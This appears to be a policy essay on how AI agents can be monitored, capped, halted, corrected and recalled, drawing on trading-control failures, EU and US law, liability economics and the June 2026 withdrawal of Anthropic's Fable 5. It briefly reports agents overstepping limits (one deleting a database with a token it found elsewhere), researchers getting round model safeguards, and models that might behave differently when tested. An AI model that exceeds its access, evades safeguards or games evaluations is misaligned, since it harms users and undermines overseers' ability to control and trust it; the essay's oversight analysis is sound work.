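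A defect shared by many copies makes the worst case much worse, even if the average harm stays the same. Suppose 1,000 businesses each use an agent that has a 1 percent chance of a serious defect. If the agents are unrelated, about ten will have one. If they are all copies of one product, there is a 99 percent chance that none has the defect and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but a support team that can help ten customers may be overwhelmed by 1,000. Using another copy of the same model to check the agent's work may not help much, since it could overlook the same errors. However, one correction can repair every copy.

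Some errors keep causing losses until someone corrects them. If an agent assigns 864 wrong tax codes a day and each costs a customer €1 a day, customers lose about €97,000 in 15 days and €389,000 in 30, because the total grows with the square of the delay.

Some harm can be reversed, but usually only for a limited time. With a 48-hour window like Railway's, a provider that discovers the fault after 15 days can undo the latest 1,728 failures but not the 11,232 before them. A provider that discovers it within two days can undo every failure up to that point.

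### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the US stockbroker Knight Capital caused over $460 million in losses in about 45 minutes. The program acted far faster than people could follow, though it was not an AI agent. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was installing new code on its eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that setting activated it on the eighth server. Power Peg had counted completed trades to determine when to stop. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting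 the function, so it now sent orders continuously.

The program turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, making roughly 1,500 trades a second. It lost an average of about $115 per trade and $10 million per minute. Almost every trade was a mistake, so the failure rate during the incident was close to 100%, far higher than years of normal operation would have suggested.

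Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had understood the warnings would have had up to an hour and a half to fix the fault before the opening.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as trading began, but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers searched for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on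 those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is often the quickest way to correct an AI agent, but it can be dangerous when other parts of the system have changed, as they had at Knight.

Knight did not need to know the cause to disconnect the program. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that blocked orders. Those positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so at a steady pace they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Automatically blocking further orders at that point would probably have kept the loss below $1 million.

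Knight's loss also does not measure the effect on other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

Knight had an earlier chance to correct its controls in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk generated live prices from test data. It changed that desk's system and added a check to its disaster recovery procedure, but did not consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised these changes for addressing only the exact problem that had occurred. An AI provider could similarly correct every incident it reports and still be unprepared for the next one.

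### What electronic trading rules require

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), already applied to Knight when its program failed. It requires brokers to have controls to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. In its reviews, Knight never considered what would happen if its order-routing program malfunctioned. Its chief executive signed a certificate less than five months before the failure, but because of a drafting error, the certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

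The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to:

- set limits before release on the algorithm's orders, its positions and the number of markets it uses;
- automatically block orders with the wrong price or an unusually large size, and limit how many messages the algorithm can send;
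- disable the system after a set number of repeated trades, until a designated employee turns it on again;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event;
- be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, which the rules call "kill functionality";
- assess their systems and controls every year, and remedy any deficiencies they find.

A five-second wait for an alert is too long for some faults. At Knight's average rate, the program would have made about 7,400 trades and lost $850,000 in that time. The automatic limits therefore have to contain the fastest losses, and the alerts help people deal with the losses those limits miss.

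According to ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, a firm should be able to use the kill function to withdraw all its orders at once with a single decision. But the function cancels only unfilled orders, so it could not have reversed Knight's completed trades.

The EU rules also cover brokers that let clients trade through the broker's connection to an exchange. The broker must check every client's orders against its own limits, which the client cannot change. A similar rule for AI agents would go beyond the AI Act by requiring a company like Railway to check the commands agents send it, whatever safeguards the agent's provider has installed.

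### Have these rules reduced losses?

There seems to be no direct evidence that automatic checks have prevented costly trading errors. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that the US checks slowed orders down and drove out some strategies that depended on speed, but made trading cheaper for investors. This suggests that automatic checks need not harm a market, but the study does not measure how many costly errors they prevent. Losses on the scale of Knight Capital's are so rare that comparing the years before and after a rule would prove little.

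A mistake at Citigroup gives a better idea of what each kind of control can do. On 2 May 2022, a trader at its London-based trading company meant to sell $58 million of shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the company's two UK regulators, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field and created an order worth $444 billion. The system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only 18 visible at a time, and the trader clicked through them. Because a data feed was missing, the system also showed the order's value as minus 58 million, which the trader took for the expected amount.

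According to the FCA, the other UK regulator, automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. Further automatic controls suspended $163 billion. That left roughly $30 billion, which an algorithm was selling gradually. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion.

Automatic limits therefore held back more than 90 percent of the order. A person stopped most of the rest, but only because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. The two monitoring teams did not help. One failed to escalate 284 alerts. The other's system filtered out most of the alerts it received, and the team sent its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

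A limit on the order's total value would have blocked all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit for about nine years, but the European desk had none that a trader could not override. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the company's trading controls since 2018, yet four years later, after internal audits and promised improvements, the European desk still lacked this control.

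Most firms now have automatic limits. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate controls on orders at all ten firms it examined, although some firms' yearly self-assessments skipped parts of the rules. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes a wider 2024 check that found most firms had such controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, still lists missing limits among its examiners' findings.

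Penalties are only part of a firm's incentive to prevent such mistakes. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013), less than 3 percent of what the fault itself had cost. *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021) puts total fines in the US rule's first decade at about $80 million. A trading firm usually bears much of the loss from its own mistake, but the provider of an AI agent may not, because the loss often falls on its customers or on strangers.

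### The objection from irreversible acts

Correction can reduce later failures but cannot prevent the first. Nannini and colleagues argue that review after the fact is therefore inadequate for some irreversible actions, such as emailing outsiders, making financial transactions, changing a live database and installing code on a live system. They conclude that for these actions EU law requires a way to intervene in real time, such as a request for confirmation, an undo function or a limit on what the agent may do automatically.

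The objection applies only if the provider's risk assessment finds that irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Most irreversible actions probably do not meet this condition. Nobody can unsend an email, for example, but few emails do serious harm. Even a loss as large as Knight's might not meet it, because the harm was purely financial. The argument also relies on the AI Act's oversight requirement for high-risk systems, so it would not cover most coding agents.

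Confirmation can also fail, as it did when Citigroup's trader had 711 chances to reconsider and took none. To avoid overloading people and delaying work, Nannini and colleagues would match oversight to the risk of each action. While an action waits for approval, the agent would pause only the steps that depend on it and continue with the others. This would make approval more practical, but a provider would still have to identify the dangerous actions in advance.

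### Keeping losses small enough to repair

A provider can limit how much harm an agent can do before anyone intervenes. Later correction can then still prevent some harm, even if people do not notice every mistake in time. Each of the following safeguards reduces a different part of the estimate.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions per unit of time | A single action can do great harm |
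| Spending cap | Total financial loss | The loss is small beside normal spending |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Failures that become permanent | Nobody checks during the delay |
| Undo function | Loss per failure | Someone has already used or copied the result |
| Automatic cut-off | Correction delay | The program does not recognise the failure |

A spending cap limits losses even if nobody understands the fault. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when the *Wall Street Journal* let an AI agent run an office vending machine, the agent lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Limiting the damage did not require anyone to predict these mistakes. An agent with a budget of $1,000 and no access to credit cannot spend $1 million, however badly it chooses.

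Spending caps are much better at limiting sudden, large losses than small, steady ones. Suppose an agent normally spends €1 million a day and has a daily cap of €1.1 million. If it suddenly starts paying the wrong people, it can lose at most €1.1 million that day. But if it wastes one euro in every 10,000, it loses €100 a day while its spending stays under the cap. Only monitoring will find that fault, and there is time to find it because the loss grows slowly.

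The cap must also account for shared defects. If 1,000 customers use the same agent with the same cap, a bad update could cost them €1.1 billion in a day. A provider would need a combined limit across all copies, much as the US trading rule requires limits for the broker as a whole. EU trading rules also require firms to base their risk limits partly on their capital, and a provider could likewise set its combined limit at an amount it can afford to repay. Otherwise, one failure could bankrupt the provider, and customers might not receive the compensation they were promised.

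These limits should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Nannini and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may fail to follow it. If an agent only has to summarise emails, its connection to the mail service should let it read messages but not send or delete them. A cap on payments should likewise be part of the payment system, where the agent cannot change it.

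### Harms that remain

Some harms are too serious to accept even once. If an agent controls a car or a patient's medication, its first mistake may kill someone, and correcting it quickly protects only people it might harm later. Limits on speed or dosage can make such a mistake less likely to be fatal. A spending cap doesn't prevent these deaths, and delaying the agent's actions may be impossible or itself dangerous.

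Correction also cannot make a published medical file or company secret private again. The safest limit is to deny the agent access to such information, or to any means of sending it out. If the task requires both, a person may have to approve each disclosure.

A recruitment agent that discriminates spends no more money than a fair one, so a spending limit would not catch it. Holding its rejections for 48 hours helps only if someone can recognise the pattern in that time. Suppose half of all qualified applicants normally reach an interview, but a fault reduces the share to 40 percent for one group. The provider would need roughly 400 qualified applicants from each group, by a standard calculation, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By then, about 40 people would have wrongly missed an interview. Faster monitoring would not lower that number, because the fault becomes detectable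 only after enough applicants have been affected. The provider could avoid this harm by testing each update on past applications before release, or by holding back rejections until it has enough to compare.

Agents can also do harm outside the systems that limit them. The agent at PocketOS used an access token it found elsewhere, so limiting its own credentials would not have prevented the deletion. A delay before the host carried out the deletion, like the one Railway later added, would have let PocketOS cancel it. But an agent that can search the internet may still find a host with weaker safeguards and do permanent damage there.

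Many agents can also cause a large loss together while each stays within its limits. If agents at 50 firms react to the same news by selling the same shares, the price could collapse even if no firm exceeds its own cap. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers for this, which pause trading when prices move too far. Few other systems that agents use have an equivalent, and no single provider could install one for all of them.

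## Can regulators make providers report, correct and withdraw AI systems?

Most monitoring and correction duties depend on a provider admitting that its system has failed. Reporting an incident that no outsider has noticed can expose the provider to an investigation, claims for damages and lost customers that it might otherwise avoid. Cruise's first crash reports, for example, left out that its car had dragged a woman along the road.

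### What makes silence expensive

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a provider €10 million in repairs, compensation and lost sales. If the provider stays silent, it has a 10 percent chance of being found out, in which case it pays the same €10 million plus a fine. Silence is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds €90 million. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, any fine above €10 million makes reporting cheaper. This calculation is crude, because many managers obey the law without weighing the costs, and OpenAI reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki even though it may not have had to. But it suggests that people who can expose an incident matter as much as the size of the fine.

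Employees are often the first to know about a problem with an AI system. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, so an employer may not dismiss or demote them for reporting. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Victims can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, but only if they realise that an AI system was involved. A deployer that suspects a risk must inform the authority as well as the provider, so the two companies can't lawfully settle the matter in private.

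Business partners can also report a problem. In June 2026 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials how its researchers had got around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A partner does not expose itself by reporting another company, but it may have commercial motives.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. For breaches of the main duties for high-risk systems, including corrective action under Article 20, the maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect or misleading answers is 1 percent or €7.5 million. In the example above, a €90 million fine is possible only if the provider's turnover is at least €3 billion.

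Failing to report an incident is not among the breaches listed in Article 99, so member states set their own penalties for it, and these could differ from one country to another. An authority might still argue that a provider that fails to report also lacks a proper quality management system, which is a listed breach.

Under Article 99, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company reported the breach itself, cooperated and reduced the harm. These steps can lead to a lower fine but don't guarantee one. US aviation offers stronger protection. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA usually avoids a penalty, unless there was an accident or a crime. Similar protection would suit near misses by AI agents, where there is no victim to compensate and the authority mainly needs the information.

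### When liability works better than regulation

Liability lets victims claim compensation for harm. If a provider expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take care without a regulator telling it how. The question of when this is enough is an old one in economics. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a journal in 1984, identified four factors that decide it:

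- whether companies or the authority know more about the risks;
- whether companies could pay in full for the harm they do;
- whether victims would sue;
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses most of this mathematically. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society does best if the company minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

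x + p(x) × h

But if victims sue only with probability q, and the company's assets are y, the company has a reason to minimise something smaller:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last term is the lesser of the harm and the company's assets, because victims cannot collect more than the company has.

For example, a start-up with assets of €20 million might run an agent that could do €100 million of harm, with an even chance that the victims would sue. A safeguard costing €1 million a year would cut the yearly probability of such an accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. This would reduce the expected harm to society by 0.02 × €100 million = €2 million a year, twice the safeguard's cost. But the start-up's own expected losses would fall by only 0.02 × 0.5 × €20 million = €200,000 a year, so liability gives it too little reason to buy the safeguard.

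*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses "judgment proof" to describe people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Courts can award higher damages to make up for victims who seldom sue, but this does not help when the harm already exceeds the company's assets. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists several remedies, including minimum assets for companies in risky businesses, criminal liability and safety regulation. Insurance could pay the victims, but it weakens the company's incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is. An insurer with access to an agent's logs might be able to observe this.

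Regulation falls short in the model for a different reason, which is that the authority does not know how dangerous each company is. It therefore sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Using both methods usually gives the best result. The authority can set a somewhat lower standard than it would with regulation alone, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, adding it to regulation achieves nothing. Liability alone is best if every victim would sue and every company could pay.

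For AI agents, the first factor favours liability, because the provider usually knows more about its agent than any authority does. The second and third often favour regulation. PocketOS knew within minutes that an agent had deleted its database, but applicants whom a recruitment agent wrongly rejects may never find out. Logs and incident reports can help victims trace such harm, which raises q and makes liability more effective. Because logs can help victims in this way, a provider worried about lawsuits may prefer to record little, so the law has to specify what it must record.

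Judging a provider by the harm that occurs can also be unfair. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, give the example of a lender that used a reasonable algorithm but whose borrowers default because the economy worsens. They favour rules that apply between an algorithm's training and its use, when a regulator can test the algorithm itself. To save money, the regulator could check compliance with those rules only after harm appears. Tests before use are less informative for an agent, whose behaviour depends on tools and situations that the tester may not foresee.

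### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for some victims to claim compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

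Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet. The European Union explains in the recitals that courts should treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The most important change for agents is that a manufacturer cannot use this defence for a defect in software still within its control, and being able to supply updates is enough for control. The manufacturer is therefore liable for an update that makes the product dangerous, and for failing to supply one needed to keep it safe. A provider that hosts its agent keeps this control for as long as the agent runs, so each week it delays a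 correction can add to what it owes.

The directive also helps victims prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the provider refuses, or if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The provider can try to rebut the presumption in either case. Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the provider may lawfully delete its logs, which are often the best evidence, after six months.

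Many people harmed by agents will get nothing under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves. PocketOS could not claim for its database, and a rejected applicant could not claim for a lost job, so they would have to rely on contract or discrimination law.

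The directive also does not solve the problem of providers that cannot pay. It allows member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, but does not require them to. It may even discourage providers from recalling a system, because a court may consider the recall when deciding whether the product was defective. Releasing a better version carries less risk, since under the directive an improvement alone does not make the earlier version defective.

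### What the authorities can order

Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act apply when a provider does not correct its system voluntarily. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. The authority must state its exact grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, hear from the provider first.

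If the company does not act adequately, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled there. The authority must notify the other member states and the Commission. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps. If somebody objects, Article 81 gives the Commission up to six months from the notification to decide. A disputed agent could be illegal in Ireland and on sale in France for six months, though the provider must correct it across the EU if the original finding was sound.

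Article 80 covers providers that wrongly used an exemption to keep a system out of the high-risk category. The authority can reclassify the system and require the provider to meet the high-risk rules, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them. These powers do not apply to an ordinary coding agent.

The provider's own duty to correct applies only to systems that do not conform to the Act. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority can order the company to remove the danger. The authority could use this power against a recruitment agent that discriminates even though its provider has followed every rule on data and testing.

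### Can the authorities use these powers?

Member states had to appoint their market surveillance authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide. They think the split between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office could slow intervention too. The Act's Advisory Forum, which brings in outside groups, is still very new. Uuk reports that it held only its second meeting in November 2026, where it adopted its rules of procedure.

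An authority without its own experts has to rely on what the provider tells it. Uuk describes an open letter of November 2026 in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to this reliance. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims on matters such as computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its inquiries into AI companies with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

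The Future Society, one of the three organisations, employs two of the three people who wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, so the letter is not entirely independent support for that paper's view. But the problem is real. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it thought less of the company's monitoring after seeing unpublished examples. An authority that repeated a provider's tests, or drew its own sample from the logs, could find such weaknesses without relying on the provider to disclose them.

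The letter is about general-purpose models, but checking matters for high-risk systems too. The provider of an AI recruitment agent carries out its own conformity assessment, writes its own monitoring plan and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. If it gets all three wrong, the authority may first learn of the problem from the press.

### Can a provider take a system back?

Even a well-staffed authority can only order what is physically possible, which depends on where the system runs. With a hosted model, customers send requests over the internet to computers that the provider controls. If the provider stops answering those requests, every agent that relies on the model loses it at once. The provider can also restrict the model for particular customers or tasks, as long as it can tell them apart.

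A system installed on a customer's own computers keeps running until the customer replaces it or switches it off. The provider can send a warning and an update, but some customers will not install the update. The provider could build in a licence that expires unless renewed, so that copies shut down after a withdrawal. But a hospital might then lose a system it depends on because a broken internet connection stopped the licence from renewing.

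Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to recall. Anyone who has copied the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone switch. The AI Act does not exempt a high-risk system because it is open source, so a provider could receive a recall order it cannot carry out. Authorities could still order known businesses to stop using the model and ask websites to remove it, which would reduce its use but not end it. A hosted model becomes just as hard to recall if someone steals its weights.

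### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 is the best evidence of how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model. On 9 June the company released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. A source at the company told Axios that, after Amazon's report, US officials telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not agree to do so.

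The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls to bar access by all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality, so it cut off everyone, and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. The withdrawal took less than five hours, roughly as long as the argument that preceded it. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline.

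*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that, in over 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this correction also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

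The abrupt withdrawal froze developers' automated work mid-task, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A provider could reduce the disruption by refusing new tasks first and giving running ones an hour to finish, but agents that are doing damage could do much more in that hour. Customers who switch may also end up with a model that has weaker safeguards, or one whose weights nobody can withdraw.

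People still disagree about whether the order was justified. The government's letter gave no details of the threat. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including several of its own older ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

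A source familiar with the government's thinking said instead that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that nothing would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official added that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. The two sides disagreed partly because Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced, which was minor, while the government seems to have worried about what a better bypass might produce from the same model. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi denies that there was any real bypass, but argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway and that the White House needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason.

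The order's legal basis is also unclear. Perez notes that the government never stated one and an executive order signed shortly before did not supply one. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments on AI from several countries and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. None of them fully explained when a stopped system may start again. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

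Governments and companies also have no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the bypass Amazon reported would add little to existing tools and so score low on the first criterion. But a government might withdraw models made by some of the companies writing the scale, so a regulator would have to decide for itself what score justifies a withdrawal.

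## How could monitoring duties and stopping powers be combined?

A law could require providers to end a defined failure in every copy of an agent within an hour. To comply, a provider would need monitoring that detects the failure and a stop that works everywhere the agent runs. This approach is called performance-based regulation because the law sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. For example, a building code might require a wall to withstand fire for two hours instead of requiring brick, as a more traditional code would.

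### Standards for detection, halting and loss

Agents do such different work that no single safeguard suits them all. A coding agent might meet a one-hour limit with narrow permissions and an automatic cut-off, while a recruitment agent might need hourly comparisons between groups of applicants. The table gives possible standards for an agent that issues 100 refunds a second, each worth €50. The figures are invented.

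| Standard | Example | How a company could evade it | How to prevent this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | One hour from the first failure | Start the clock when staff recognise the failure | Use the logs to date the first failure |
| Halt time | Ten minutes from the alert until no copy is running and no action is waiting | Time the halt on idle copies | Time it on busy ones |
| Loss per incident | €100,000 | Count one fault as many incidents | Add up all losses with the same cause |
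| Drills | Two a year | Prepare specially for each drill | Let an outsider choose the day and the failure |

The time limits and the cap deal with different faults. If one refund in 10,000 goes to the wrong customer, the agent makes about 42 mistakes in the 70 minutes allowed for detection and halting, and loses €2,100. A bad update that sent every refund to the wrong customer would lose €21 million in the same time, but an automatic cap would stop the agent after 20 seconds.

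In a drill, the provider would plant a harmless failure, time how long its monitoring takes to detect it, halt every copy of the agent and confirm that nothing is still running. Perez observes that none of the AI Act's duties to suspend, correct or report requires anyone to check that a system has stopped, which is why the confirmation matters.

EU trading rules already set a time limit of this kind, five seconds for an alert, but few AI rules do. Perez describes a Californian law that gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. In its 2022 internal standard, Microsoft asks developers to state how long a rollback or switch-off takes to reach every endpoint, but sets no maximum.

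### Rare failures and gamed figures

Cary Coglianese, a US legal scholar, argues in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that performance-based rules depend on how well an authority can define and measure the result it wants. Rare failures are hard to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails badly less than once in 100,000 runs, a provider needs about 300,000 runs without a bad failure. That takes about seven hours at a million runs a day, but 300 days at 1,000 runs a day, and by then the provider will probably have updated the agent many times.

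Detection and halting are easier to measure because the provider can cause failures deliberately. If it plants 59 failures and catches every one in time, it can be 95 percent confident of catching at least 95 percent of similar failures. The test provides no assurance about failures that nobody thought to plant, such as the false murder tip sent to the Philadelphia police.

For those, the law may have to regulate how a company looks for problems. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this management-based regulation, in which companies must analyse their own risks and write plans to control them. They think it suits industries where companies differ widely and results are hard to observe. The AI Act's monitoring plan is an example. A company can write a good plan and still run a dangerous agent, so drills would be a useful addition.

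Rules that judge companies by results can also punish bad luck. In an example from Gillis and colleagues, a lender's borrowers default because the economy worsens. A drill largely avoids this because it tests what the company has prepared. An authority can also require a drill before release, when nobody has been harmed.

Companies may aim for the figure and neglect its purpose. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model might behave differently during tests even if nobody programmed it to. In research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Halting drills are less exposed to this problem if the stop mechanism works outside the model.

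Somebody independent has to run or check the drills. Perez cites legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal to make AI companies hire licensed private regulators. The government would set outcomes and judge the regulators by them. Connecticut will try a weaker, voluntary version from 2027 to 2030, in which it may approve up to five organisations to verify whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. The results can be used as evidence in some private injury and property damage cases, but not when the state enforces its own laws.

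### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah reduces human control over an AI prescriber as the AI's measured performance allows. In autumn 2026, the state let Nolla Health prescribe acne creams through an app without a visit to a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. In a second stage of 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day. After that, a physician checks a sample each week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

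The state's own description differs in some details. In the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription at first. Later reviews are weekly, then monthly, and cover at least 10 percent of cases.

Regulators and outside clinicians make the most important decisions before the AI sees a patient. They approve a short list of creams and a set of "hard stops", conditions that require the AI to refuse or refer a case, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18. While the AI is handling a case, the hard stops apply automatically, and the patient can ask for a human clinician at any time. In the first stage, a physician can also reject the prescription before it takes effect.

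Afterwards, the company reports to the state every month. It must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the AI then immediately loses its power to prescribe without a physician's approval. This stop causes little disruption because patients can still get their creams. A provider of a refund agent could similarly send every refund to an employee for approval until it found the fault.

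To advance to a lighter stage, the AI must agree with physicians in at least 95 percent of cases and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". These thresholds are a weak test for rare dangers. If the AI made a serious error once in 1,000 prescriptions, there would be a 61 percent chance of seeing no such error in the first 500. If only 20 of those 500 cases involved a hard stop, an AI that missed one in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of catching all 20.

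Nolla's pilot has no published results yet, although the company says clinicians agreed with over 96 percent of its recommendations in earlier cases. The closest evidence comes from a Utah pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information. The figure rose to 97 percent when it included renewals that only the second physician approved.

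The AI would therefore have missed a 95 percent threshold on the first count and met it on the second. The second count could only rise, because nobody re-reviewed the renewals that the first physician had approved. The Utah Office of AI Policy partly addresses this in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, where it expects companies to publish how often physicians disagree with the AI alongside how often they disagree with each other.

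The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found ways a malicious user might exploit the system, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. These results suggest that the early stage is reasonably safe while physicians approve everything, but they are little evidence of what happens when physicians stop.

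Utah has since closed one gap in Doctronic's test. The company could originally move all its drugs to the next stage after 250 renewals in total, so a good record with blood pressure tablets might have helped to free antidepressants from review. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals. A fast agent would also need a minimum testing period, because one that acts 100 times a second could complete 500 cases in five seconds.

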